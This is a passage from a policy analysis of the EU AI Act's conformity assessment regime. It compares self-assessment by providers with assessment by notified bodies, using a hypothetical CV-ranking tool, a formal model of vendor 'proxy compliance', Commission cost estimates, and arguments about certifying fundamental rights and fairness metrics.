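The conclusion is easy to overstate, and an example with invented numbers shows what follows from the premises. Suppose companies develop 100 ranking tools, of which 80 meet the Act's requirements and 20 do not. All 80 compliant tools receive a CE marking. If the providers' own tests stop only two of the other 20, then 98 tools carry the marking and about 82% of them comply. A buyer learns almost nothing from the marking, since 80% of all the tools complied anyway.

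If the providers' tests stop 15 of the 20 bad tools, however, 85 tools carry the marking and 94% of them comply. Self-assessment can therefore make the marking quite informative when providers test diligently, even if no outsider tests anything. But a buyer or regulator cannot tell from the marking whether providers tested diligently. The critics establish that the marking's reliability depends on the provider's diligence, which nobody else has to check before sale. How diligent providers are is an empirical question.

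### Which premises survive a standard or a notified body

The premise that the provider controls the evidence would be much weaker if a standard fixed the tests. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), harmonised standards specify reproducible ways to demonstrate compliance, so a provider can cite a shared method instead of defending its own in detail. Smuha and Yeung mention that the rules of CENELEC, one of the bodies writing the standards, require "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods". For example, a standard for ranking tools could require providers to test them on paired CVs and set a maximum gap in their results. The provider would still run the test and report the result, but it could no longer choose an easy test.

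No such standard exists yet. In the meantime, providers can borrow from published catalogues. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) assessed facial emotion recognition software using a catalogue from the research organisation Fraunhofer. Following that catalogue does not give providers a presumption of conformity.

Shared tests can also lead both testers to miss the same failures. Suppose the software company's tests miss 30% of serious failures and an outsider's tests would miss 50%. If the two choose their tests separately, and what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses, only 15% of serious failures go undetected. If both follow the same standard, the outsider may miss exactly what the company missed. An independent tester, like the provider, finds only what it tests for, but it may test for different things and has less reason to stop looking.

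A notified body changes the argument in other ways, as the table shows for systems like the stadium software.

| Premise | Internal control | Assessment by a notified body |
|---|---|---|
| The provider controls the evidence | True until standards fix the tests | Partly true: the provider runs the first tests, but the notified body judges them and can demand or run others |
| Reading a file cannot reveal a failure that nobody tested for | True | True if the notified body only reads; its own tests could reveal such a failure |
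| The assessor gains from a favourable result | True | Weaker: the provider chooses and pays the notified body, but the Act requires the body to be independent |
| Nobody without that interest has to test before sale | True | True unless the provider's tests fail to satisfy the notified body |

A notified body that only reads the file can still spot missing tests. An assessor who has seen many face-recognition products would notice that a file contains no results for people with darker skin and could demand them, though the assessor cannot know from the file what those results would show. Internal control lacks this check because no outsider reads the file before sale.

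Re-running a test on the provider's own data would reproduce any gaps in those data. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects that its members will need access to manufacturers' data and, if necessary, independent datasets for additional testing (*European Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The association thereby concedes part of the critics' case, though its view too comes from organisations that sell assessments.

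The provider pays the notified body that assesses its system, which weakens the body's independence but does not remove it. A provider can switch to a more lenient competitor, but a notified body that approves bad products risks its reputation and its designation. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that outsiders know little about what notified bodies do in practice, partly because these bodies often outsource their work. Berendt and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over whether a paid auditor can be independent. They accept accredited assessment bodies if no dependency compromises their impartiality, and they concede that outside audits never guarantee a safe product.

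Smuha and Yeung cite the breast implants made by the French company PIP as a case in which a notified body failed. About 40,000 women in France received implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the medical grade that EU law required. A reputable German notified body had certified the product, but under the procedure PIP had chosen, it audited the quality management system and did not have to inspect the implants.

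Annex VII goes further than that procedure, but it requires the notified body to test a system only if the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests. A file that looks complete can therefore be wrong and still pass without an outside test.

### A formal model of proxy compliance

Two researchers at the University of Bath have turned part of this argument into mathematics. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that sells an AI system to a deployer while a regulator can impose penalties. Their vendor corresponds to the Act's provider. It makes two choices:

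- Auditability, *t*, is how easy the vendor makes it for others to obtain evidence about its system, for example through documentation or contractual audit rights. Deployers buy the system only if *t* reaches a fixed minimum.
- Mitigation, *e*, is how much the vendor does to reduce harm. Without mitigation, harm occurs with probability *θ*. With it, the probability falls to *θ* − *e*, but never below zero.

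The deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring pays off only if the deployer can act on what it finds, and a high cost of switching to another vendor, *s*, makes that harder. Auditability and monitoring together determine *p*, the chance that harm leaves usable evidence. A separate term, *Δ*, represents the independent capacity of outsiders to check the system without relying on the vendor's cooperation. The vendor's expected penalty is

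penalty scale × (*θ* − *e*) × (*p* + *Δ*).

The vendor always stops at the minimum auditability because going further would cost money, attract no additional buyers and make a penalty more likely. It then decides how much to reduce harm by weighing the cost against the expected penalty. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when the vendor meets the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

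In the worked example, harm has a 60% probability without mitigation, the minimum auditability is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and eliminating harm would be best for society.

| Setting | Switching cost *s* | Outside capacity *Δ* | Mitigation *e* | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer locked in, no outside checks | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier switching and outside checks | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0% |

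An outside capacity (*Δ*) of about 0.42 would be enough to eliminate harm, however costly switching is. More generally, Burnat and Davidson prove that a large enough *Δ* always ends proxy compliance. In their model, *t* covers documents that the provider controls, and *Δ* covers evaluation that regulators control. On this reading, adding pages to the ranking tool's file does not have the same effect as giving an authority the means to test the tool.

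These results depend on three assumptions. The first is that buyers care only whether a system reaches the minimum. If employers paid more for tools that outsiders could inspect, some vendors would go beyond the minimum. The second is that the vendor cannot influence *Δ*, which adds directly to its expected penalty. The proof that enough outside capacity works follows almost immediately from this, and Burnat and Davidson warn that a ceremonial or captured audit contributes little to *Δ*. The third is that everyone knows the underlying risk *θ*. The model therefore explains why a company might leave a known problem unsolved, but not why it might fail to notice one.

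The model also doesn't show that documentation is useless. Its equations imply that raising the minimum auditability from 0.2 to about 0.92, with the example's other numbers unchanged, would eliminate harm without any outside capacity. A defender of the Act could argue that Annex IV sets a high minimum because it requires signed test reports and group-specific accuracy figures. The example can't settle whether it does, because Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. Their model also omits competition between vendors and the effect of a bad reputation on later sales.

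### Would fines solve the problem?

One reply to the critics is that a company that invents test results takes a serious risk. The people responsible sign the test reports, and providers face penalties for breaking the rules and for giving authorities false information.

This answers the worry about dishonesty fairly well, but its effect depends on how likely someone is to uncover the lie. A €5 million fine with a one-in-five chance of detection costs a company €1 million on average. A legislator can compensate for weak detection with larger fines. In the worked example, a penalty about 3.3 times as large would eliminate harm even with a locked-in deployer and no outside checks.

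Fines can help only indirectly with failures that the provider does not know about. If the software company never tested how its tool treats parents, its file contains no lie. But Article 9 obliges providers to identify reasonably foreseeable risks, so a company that fears a fine for neglecting this duty may search harder. Fear of a fine can also discourage searching, because a test that reveals a problem leaves a signed report in a file that authorities can request. If nobody ran the test, there is no report, and an authority would have to show that the company should have foreseen the risk.

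It would also have to learn of the problem. Wachter points out, in discussing liability law, that people often do not know that an AI system has discriminated against them. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. Someone has to compare many applications to find the pattern, and a larger fine does not ensure that anyone will.

### Tests by an outsider or tests of the model?

The four premises are about who does the testing, and none of them mentions the model. They would all still hold if the software company exhaustively tested the language model separately from the tool. If an authority ran paired CVs through the finished tool, it would supply the independent evidence the critics find lacking, without examining the language model separately.

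The argument therefore supports some kind of independent testing, but does not by itself support a requirement to test models. That requirement depends on the further premise that testing the finished system either misses important failures that testing the model would catch, or cannot trace such failures to their cause. Burnat and Davidson cite research by Casper and colleagues which found that querying a model from outside is not enough for a rigorous audit. That finding concerns how much access an auditor needs, and a critic could reject internal control without accepting the finding.

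## The case for assessing the provider and the system's use

Defenders of the Act's procedure make four arguments. The first is that risk comes from how people use an AI system, so assessors should examine the whole system and its purpose. The second is that a company's working methods matter more than any single inspection. The third is that providers know their products best and lose money when those products fail. The fourth is that outside tests for every use listed in Annex III would cost too much, especially for small firms. The first two arguments concern what an assessor should examine, and an independent body could examine both the system's use and the provider's working methods. Only the last two are reasons to leave the assessment to the provider.

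### Risk comes from use

A language model's level of risk depends on how it is used. Software that converts CVs into a uniform layout can run on the same model as the ranking tool, and a flaw that does no harm in the layout software can prevent applicants from getting interviews when it affects the ranking tool.

Even two tools that score job applicants can turn the same flaw into different results. Suppose both use a model that gives people who took parental leave two points too few on a scale of 100, and 300 applicants have scores spread evenly between 70 and 100. One company's tool rejects only applicants who score below 40, so the flaw changes nothing. Another company's tool selects the top 20 for interview. There are ten applicants for each point, so losing two points moves a parent from 15th place to about 35th, and they miss the interview. Testing the model would reveal the same two-point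 error in both cases. To learn whom the error harms, an assessor has to test the complete system with its cut-off and its typical applicants.

Interviewees in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung foundation, also argued that a system's impact depends on its context of use, which developers cannot reliably assess in advance. The study drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the HR technology company Empion, compared regulating the underlying technology to regulating computers because someone might write a ransom note on one. The German AI Association supported the study, and the researchers chose participants for their range of views, so the interviews are better evidence of companies' opinions than of how harm arises.

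This argument, taken to its limit, also undermines the provider's own assessment. If developers cannot foresee harm, the software company's checks before sale achieve little, and the law should place most duties on employers. The European Commission, in its *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the proposed Act, considered such an approach for systems that threaten fundamental rights. Providers would have had duties to document and inform, and users would have done more of the risk management. The Commission rejected it because design and development strongly affect whether a system is trustworthy, and because existing law already bound users but left gaps in producers' obligations.

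The argument from use therefore works only if testers can realistically reproduce the intended use before sale and customers then use the product roughly as the provider intended. If both conditions hold, the system is a better object of assessment than the model alone. But the argument gives no reason to prefer internal control, because a notified body could feed 300 CVs into the finished tool just as the software company could.

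### Working methods and continued checks

Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single examination of a continuously learning or opaque system is "inconclusive" unless the assessor also examines the organisation behind it. A system that keeps learning can get worse after the inspection, and nobody can adequately predict how an opaque one will behave in every situation. Much therefore depends on how the company handles changes and unexpected behaviour.

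However, written procedures alone prove little, because whether a company follows them only becomes clear over time. Jacobs and colleagues therefore also call for continuous surveillance of the system under operating conditions. They mention feedback loops that make a system more biased over time. For instance, a tool that ranks job applicants might learn from an employer's past hires. If it placed few parents near the top, the employer would hire few parents, and the tool would learn to rank them even lower.

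Products that do not learn after sale can change too. If the supplier of the language model releases a new version every three months, a test of the first version covers one of the 16 that the ranking tool will use over four years. The first assessment can cover later versions only if the provider planned for them. The European Commission compared this approach to one that the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed for medical software in 2019.

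Jacobs and colleagues want assessments of both the organisation and the AI system to be mandatory, and they do not offer their argument as a defence of internal control. They criticised the Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus because it would sometimes have allowed assessors to examine only the organisation. They also fault Annex VI for lacking a counterpart to Annex VII's periodic audits. The Digital Omnibus did not close this gap for the ranking tool.

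Giving quality management this much weight is justified only if good procedures usually lead to good products and someone verifies that the company follows them. Audits of procedures can miss an unlawful product, as they did with the PIP breast implants. Auditors also need something definite to check. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, saw a need to translate the proposed Act's vague concepts into verifiable criteria and to strengthen the safeguards around internal checks. Without verifiable criteria, an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for keeping bias "acceptable" but cannot judge whether the company's limit is too generous.

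### Why the Commission chose internal control

The European Commission considered requiring internal checks for all high-risk systems, or third-party assessment for all of them, and proposed a mix of the two. It reasoned that AI regulation was at an early stage, that the sector was very innovative and that "expertise for auditing is just about to be accumulated". It kept third-party assessment for products that already underwent it.

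The Commission reported that 62% of respondents to its public consultation wanted a combination of checks before and after sale. Respondents did not clearly favour either third-party assessment of high-risk applications, which 28% supported, or self-assessment before sale, which 21% supported. Businesses also liked the combination best, but their second choice was self-assessment.

The Commission's case for internal checks depended on strong enforcement afterwards. It said they could be "effective and reasonable" if providers fully documented their compliance and well-funded authorities investigated products systematically, without waiting for complaints. Yet it estimated that each member state would need only 1 to 25 full-time staff for supervision. By comparison, it said data protection authorities usually had 20 to 60 staff in small states and 150 to 250 in large ones.

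The Commission also assumed that a large set of harmonised standards could be ready within three to four years, or by 2025. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union acknowledged that the delays had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". Internal control therefore still lacks much of the support the Commission expected.

A shortage of auditors justifies internal control only while the shortage lasts. Vera Lúcia Raposo notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that notified bodies able to assess products under several EU laws at once remain scarce. If every provider of an Annex III system had to wait for one, useful products could reach the market late. But notified bodies have little reason to train assessors of recruitment software while the law does not require providers to submit it to them, so waiting for them to build that capacity before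 requiring their assessment could take a very long time.

### Do providers have the knowledge and motive to test well?

The software company knows which CV formats its tool misreads, what customers complain about and which fixes have failed. An outside tester has to discover all this in a few days. The company can also test every new version during development, when faults are easiest to correct.

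A provider that tests badly risks legal and financial consequences as well as a bad reputation. Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's main obligations. An authority can also order a product off the market, which could be worse than a fine for a company with only one product. Jacobs and colleagues also warn that a CE marking does not protect providers against product liability claims.

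Some companies respond to these pressures. Zerhusen told Hacker and colleagues that Empion had started analysing risks and validating its systems early, and that the Act's requirements were "by no means unfeasible". Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, said that tenders had begun to demand compliance with all present and future legal requirements. Soeder found this wording vague, but such demands suggest that buyers can push providers to prepare before any authority does.

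The claim that providers know their products best is only partly true when they build on another company's model. A small legal technology firm told Hacker and colleagues that it had "no real insight" into how open-source models were trained, which made compliance in high-risk uses extremely difficult. The maker of the ranking tool may likewise know a lot about recruitment but very little about why its language model ranks one CV above another.

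Incentives also depend on enforcement. Zerhusen complained that companies preparing for the Act were at a disadvantage because others ignored it while there was no authority to enforce it. The high-risk rules did not yet apply at the time of the interviews, so the companies ignoring the Act were free to wait. Their behaviour still suggests that some firms will not invest in compliance until they expect someone to check.

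The threat of a fine may be modest for small companies, because Article 99 caps their fines at the lower of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €2 million faces a fine of at most €60,000. If it thinks the chance of being caught is one in ten, the expected fine is no more than €6,000, about what the Commission expected compliance to cost for one system. An order to withdraw the product would add to the threat, but, like a fine, it requires an authority to discover the problem.

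Liability puts less pressure on providers to comply than the Commission hoped. In 2021 it planned new liability rules for AI as an extra incentive, but it later withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers harms such as injury and damaged property, so a job applicant who was not offered an interview could not normally use it against the software company.

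The argument from incentives is therefore strongest where failures are visible and victims can trace them to the provider. A hospital has a good chance of noticing when an AI-based medical device injures patients, but neither employers nor parents are likely to notice when a ranking tool undervalues parents. Yet many medical devices need third-party assessment and the ranking tool does not, so in recruitment, at least, the Act relies on the provider's incentives where they are weak.

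### What outside assessment would cost

The cost argument needs numbers, and the European Commission published some in 2021. It assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop.

| Item, per AI system unless stated otherwise | Commission's estimate |
|---|---|
| Meeting the data requirements | €2,763 |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Accuracy and robustness, for companies that do not already follow good practice | €10,733 |
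| Human oversight, paid by the user | €5,000–8,000 a year |
| Notified body's review of the technical documentation | €3,000–7,500 |
| Notified body's first audit of the quality management system | €1,000–2,000 per day |

The Commission expected companies to take some of these measures anyway, so it estimated the provider's extra cost of compliance at about €6,000–7,000 per system. A notified body's review of the file could therefore double that cost.

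This would burden small firms most. The Commission put the average annual value added of a micro-enterprise (fewer than ten employees) at €69,000. Compliance and outside review of a single system would together cost 13–21% of that. For an average large company, with a value added of €71.6 million, the share would be about 0.02%. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, since a firm that can spend €170,000 on developing a system is probably larger than the average micro-enterprise, and notified bodies must consider a company's size when setting fees.

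The total cost looks less alarming. The Commission estimated that third-party assessment would cost around €100 million under its proposal and €1–3 billion if it covered all AI systems. But critics of internal control want it for high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5–15% of all AI systems. Its other assumptions imply that reviewing every high-risk system would cost roughly €65–490 million.

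These figures cover one to two and a half days of reading documents and no independent testing of the product. For comparison, the Commission cited basic cybersecurity certifications that cost €25,000–35,000 in France and about €40,000 in the Netherlands. If testing an AI system cost as much, it would add 15–24% to the assumed development cost. Cost is therefore a fairly weak argument against having an outsider read the documents, but a much stronger one against having an outsider test the product.

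During the debate over the proposal, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, gave a much larger figure, warning that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), the research institute whose estimates lay behind this number, replied that it was too high. CEPS had put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance, and only a company without any such system would pay the full amount. The Commission's own figures may be too low. Haataja and Bryson (2021) point out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission left out some categories of cost that its supporting study had included.

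The Act requires a quality management system under internal control too, so the cost of that system is an argument for lighter requirements or help for small firms, not against notified bodies. Notified bodies add only their fees and the time and delay that their work causes.

The European Commission acknowledged that some recruitment software might be profitable only if its provider did not have to stop it from discriminating against women. In such cases, it wrote, the right not to suffer discrimination should prevail over the lost business. By the same reasoning, high cost alone does not make outside assessment disproportionate. Defenders of internal control must also show that outside assessment would prevent too little harm to justify its cost.

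### Does the Act already demand too much?

Raposo goes beyond the cost argument and claims that the Act overregulates high-risk AI, and that the Digital Omnibus mostly provided more time without fixing the flaws in the Act's design. Raposo argues that the Act's standards are meant to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that suits one field may mean almost nothing in another. Rules this complex also favour companies with "enough lawyers, money and time", in Raposo's view, and authorities may apply them inconsistently, which does not protect fundamental rights either.

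If Raposo is right, a new duty to evaluate models would further complicate a law that small companies already struggle to follow. But the complaint also applies to internal control. A software company that assesses its own ranking tool has to interpret the same rules, and no assessor will tell it before sale whether its interpretation is correct.

Hacker and colleagues propose reducing the burden by letting sector-specific law govern more high-risk systems, which they describe as clarifying the rules rather than deregulating. The online bank N26 told them that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with risk-management rules that German banks already follow. Tiplu wanted the notified body that examines its medical software to add the AI Act's requirements to its existing checklist. Tiplu was asking for a single outside assessment, not for permission to assess itself.

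Sector rules can replace the Act's requirements only if they address the same risks. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that most sector rules do, because a procedure that finds faults in physical production may miss a decline in an AI system's performance during use or a shift towards unfair decisions.

No such sector law covers recruitment software. For AI at work, Hacker and colleagues suggest a separate EU law based on Article 153 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers social policy. That law could specify tests suited to hiring, such as comparing paired CVs, but legislators would still have to decide whether the provider or an outsider should run them.

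## The case that fundamental rights cannot be certified like product safety

A third group of critics doubts that anyone can check before sale whether the ranking tool is acceptable, an assumption that critics and defenders of internal control share. They argue that whether a decision respects a right such as non-discrimination depends on the person, the reasons and the setting, so neither a technical file nor a test of the model can show in advance that it will.

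Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart". Yet it is also meant to protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination. Ződi, in the blog post *The EU AI Act* (2024), describes two mismatches between product rules and fundamental rights. Product rules set out in advance what a manufacturer must do, whereas courts decide what a right requires afterwards, in particular cases. Product rules also rest mostly on measurable properties. A laboratory can check whether a toy contains a prohibited substance, but the AI Act has almost no numerical criteria.

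The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. For a machine that might crush a hand, engineers can count accidents and grade injuries. Smuha and Yeung see no equivalent for rights, which they call "political constructs". To decide whether someone has infringed a right, a judge has to consider its scope and the local context. They therefore seriously doubt that general standards could ever measure rights in numbers and still reflect how courts interpret them. If they are right, it is unclear what the Act means when it requires the remaining risk to a right to be "acceptable". A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes this language as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

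Other scholars are more open to the possibility that the Act can work. Almada and Petit (2025) warn in *The EU AI Act* that the combination of product safety and fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two legal traditions. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that methods for managing risks to rights are less mature than those for health and safety. Practice can improve these methods, but it would not remove the problem that Smuha and Yeung describe.

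### How courts decide discrimination cases

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains the two forms of discrimination in EU law. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, and the law allows very few exceptions. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For example, a police force that rejects applicants under 1.70 metres must justify the rule, because it excludes most women even though it doesn't mention sex.

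A ranking tool that marks down career breaks also applies a neutral rule, but the rule disadvantages women if they take more breaks than men. Whether an employer may use the tool depends on the employer's reasons. An airline might be able to justify preferring pilots with recent flying hours, while a company hiring accountants would probably struggle to defend the same preference. The software company could measure the same gap between women's and men's rankings for both employers, and only one employer might be breaking the law. Testing the tool before sale cannot account for an employer's justification, because no employer has given one yet.

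Courts also decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious a disadvantage must be and what evidence to admit. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that this flexibility is intentional. EU law avoids fixed statistical limits because the seriousness of a disparity depends on the type of harm and on whether it reflects a wider injustice in the country concerned. So when a developer asks what fairness score would make a product legal, the answer is usually "it depends", as Weerts and colleagues put it.

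### The choices behind an accuracy figure

A developer has to make value judgements before measuring a model's accuracy, even though accuracy looks easier to certify than fairness. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to test on and what result is good enough. Its main example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Because melanoma is rare, software that never detected it could still be right in almost every case.

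The same problem arises in recruitment. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and 15 of them are suitable. A tool that rejects everyone is right about 285 people, so it is 95% accurate. The table compares two tools that are more useful.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants invited | 20 | 10 |
| Suitable applicants invited | 12 | 9 |
| Unsuitable applicants invited | 8 | 1 |
| Suitable applicants missed | 3 | 6 |
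| Accuracy (share of all 300 decisions that are correct) | 96.3% | 97.7% |
| Precision (share of invited applicants who are suitable) | 60% | 90% |
| Recall (share of suitable applicants whom the tool invites) | 80% | 60% |

Tool B has the higher accuracy and precision, and tool A has the higher recall. Accuracy counts a wasted interview and a missed applicant equally. If missing a suitable applicant counts three times as much, tool A has the lower penalty, with 17 points (8 + 3 × 3) to tool B's 19 (1 + 6 × 3). An employer short of time might reject that weighting, while an applicant might find it too low. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some people object to any such weighting in medicine, because it weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of the health service.

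The choice of test data also determines which groups a test can detect errors for. A developer can include the right proportions of women and of older people but very few older women, so the test would reveal little about how the tool treats them. The developer might set the pass mark by comparing the tool with human recruiters, but would have to choose between the average recruiter and the best one. The pass mark may also need to be higher for software that replaces a specialist than for software that assists one.

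These examples weaken the sharp contrast between safety and rights. Missing a melanoma is a health risk, but assessing software that detects melanomas also requires value judgements, and regulators have long certified medical devices. The need for value judgements therefore cannot alone explain why certification could work for safety but not for rights. The stronger reason is that whether an unequal result is lawful may depend on a particular employer's justification, which the software company cannot know in advance.

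Accuracy figures are also averages over many people, even though rights belong to individuals. Two models can be equally accurate overall yet reject different applicants, which is called predictive multiplicity. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) connects this to the Act's accuracy rules. If a provider's model rejects an applicant whom an equally accurate model would accept, the applicant has reason to ask why the provider chose that model, and average accuracy doesn't explain that choice.

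### When two fairness measures conflict

Fairness measures involve similar choices. Two common ones are:

- **Equal selection rates:** the tool invites the same share of applicants from each group.
- **Equal true-positive rates:** the tool invites the same share of *qualified* applicants from each group.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 40 interview places. By the employer's definition, 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The tool identifies qualified applicants without error and invites only them.

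| | Policy 1: equal selection rates | Policy 2: equal true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Men invited | 20 | 25 |
| Women invited | 20 | 15 |
| Selection rate, men / women | 20% / 20% | 25% / 15% |
| True-positive rate, men / women | 40% / 67% | 50% / 50% |

When a tool invites only qualified people, a group's selection rate equals its share of qualified applicants multiplied by its true-positive rate. If the shares differ, as they do here (50% of men and 30% of women), the tool cannot equalise both rates between the groups unless it invites nobody. It could equalise them if it also invited unqualified people, for example by choosing 20 qualified men, 12 qualified women and 8 unqualified women, but it would then pass over 18 qualified women in favour of unqualified ones. A better model would not remove the conflict, since this one already makes no mistakes about who is qualified.

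The definition of "qualified" is open to dispute. Suppose the employer requires five uninterrupted years of experience, and 20 women miss out only because they took parental leave. If the employer drops the word "uninterrupted" and no more men qualify, 50 women are qualified too. The tool can then invite 20 men and 20 women and satisfy both measures. Whether the employer may insist on uninterrupted experience depends on whether the requirement is justified, and testing the model cannot determine that.

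### Who should make the value choices?

A harmonised standard could set one fairness measure and limit for everyone, but Smuha and Yeung doubt that standards bodies are competent to choose them. The experts who write standards come mainly from engineering and computer science and typically know little about how courts decide whether an interference with a right is justified. Smuha and Yeung saw a similar lack of knowledge when they helped an EU expert group pilot a checklist for trustworthy AI. Most respondents were mystified by the checklist's requirement to consider fundamental rights.

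They also question the legitimacy of such standards, because neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto them. The legal scholar Kaminski (2026) calls the Act a "legal exoskeleton" around softer technical standards, and sees threats to both its substance and its legitimacy. The task is also new for assessors. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites an analysis by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which found that no other product standards under the EU's New Legislative Framework have to cover fundamental rights in this way.

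Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the future standard on accuracy to prescribe a procedure and leave the main value judgements to providers. Each software company would then set its own limits. If the standard set them instead, a largely private committee would be making a political decision. The Commission could set limits in common specifications, which would at least make a public institution responsible for them, but a limit suited to accountants might still be wrong for pilots.

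### Discrimination law still applies

One reply to the rights objection is that the Act does not replace the courts. Recital 9 leaves rights and remedies under other EU laws, including employment and data protection law, "unaffected and fully applicable". An employer could therefore lose a discrimination case over a tool even if the tool has a valid CE marking. Smuha and Yeung themselves expect existing data protection and human rights law to become even more important as AI spreads.

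Article 86 of the Act also gives people a new right to demand an explanation from the deployer of most Annex III systems when a decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could learn that a career break lowered their score, but might not learn how the tool treated other applicants.

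A CE marking therefore does not make discrimination lawful, but victims still have to notice the discrimination. Wachter and colleagues point out that an algorithm gives them fewer signs of it than a prejudiced person does.

Existing law also has gaps. According to Weerts and colleagues, the EU's equality directives do not cover disadvantage based on income or social background. The Court of Justice has refused to recognise "combined" discrimination on two grounds when the claimant could not prove discrimination on either ground alone. A tool that disadvantages only older women might therefore be hard to challenge, even if a test clearly showed the pattern.

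### Tests can supply evidence without deciding the case

Another reply is that a tester can measure a disparity and leave a court to decide whether it is lawful. In a discrimination case, the claimant must first present enough evidence for a judge to presume discrimination. The employer must then disprove it or, for indirect discrimination, justify the rule. Statistics are not required at the first stage, but they can help a claimant who has no other evidence.

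Despite its title, Wachter and colleagues' article proposes a standard statistic for this purpose, "conditional demographic disparity". It compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of successful ones, among people who are alike in a relevant respect. If the tool in the 40-interview example equalises true-positive rates, women make up 53% of all rejected applicants but 37.5% of those invited, which points to a disparity. Among qualified applicants, women make up 37.5% of both those rejected and those invited, so the disparity disappears. The court still has to decide whether the employer's definition of "qualified" is a fair basis for the comparison.

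Testing can help protect fundamental rights. A regulator could require providers of hiring tools to measure and disclose disparities in how the tools treat different groups of applicants, without setting a universal pass mark. But a good result does not prove that every employer will use the tool lawfully. The evidence also has to reach applicants and courts, which internal control does not ensure.

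Tests also miss failures that lie outside the model. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Ződi thinks the main problem was the misuse of sensitive data and breaches of the rules on automated decisions, among other failings, rather than a malfunctioning AI system. Ződi thinks the Act's mechanisms could have prevented the scandal, but only because people now understand it so well. Ződi expects society to discover AI's effects on most rights through trial and error.

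### Impact assessments by deployers

Article 27 responds more directly to the point about context by requiring some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. *Article 27*, an online copy of the amended provision, lists what they must describe:

- how they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- which groups it is likely to affect
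- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how they will handle complaints

The Article 27 duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, when they use Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure. It also covers deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that uses the ranking tool to hire staff must carry out an assessment, but an ordinary supermarket chain need not. Because Article 27 does not apply to most private recruitment, it cannot fill the gap that the provider's assessment leaves there.

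Even where the duty applies, the deployer does not have to test the system. It must notify the market surveillance authority of the results of its assessment but does not need the authority's approval. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, which could leave out the local details that make the assessment useful. Ződi predicts that organisations will mostly copy template documents, as many do with data protection assessments. The AI Office must develop a questionnaire, including an automated tool, to simplify the task, but this may also encourage copying.

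Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, is more optimistic and sees the assessments as a "critical lever" for member states to protect rights. Gill-Pedro argues that public authorities may conduct broader assessments than Article 27 requires, or decide not to use an AI system at all, without giving its provider grounds to challenge them under the EU's internal market rules. On this view, a council can refuse to use the ranking tool if it concludes that the tool would treat returning parents unfairly, even if the tool has a valid CE marking.

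## Whether documents show how an AI system behaves

As of December 2026, no Annex III system has had to pass the Act's conformity assessment, so nobody can yet compare the files providers will write with how their systems behave. All the evidence on this question is indirect and comes from a trial self-assessment, a set of invented files, medical software and a New York law on hiring tools.

A system with good documentation can still work badly, and the remedy depends on the reason. The provider may never have run the test that would expose the fault, or may have run a poor one. An independent evaluation can help in both cases. If the provider ran a good test but kept the result from the people who needed it, publishing the result would help more. If an authority had the result and did nothing, only better enforcement would help.

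### A trial self-assessment

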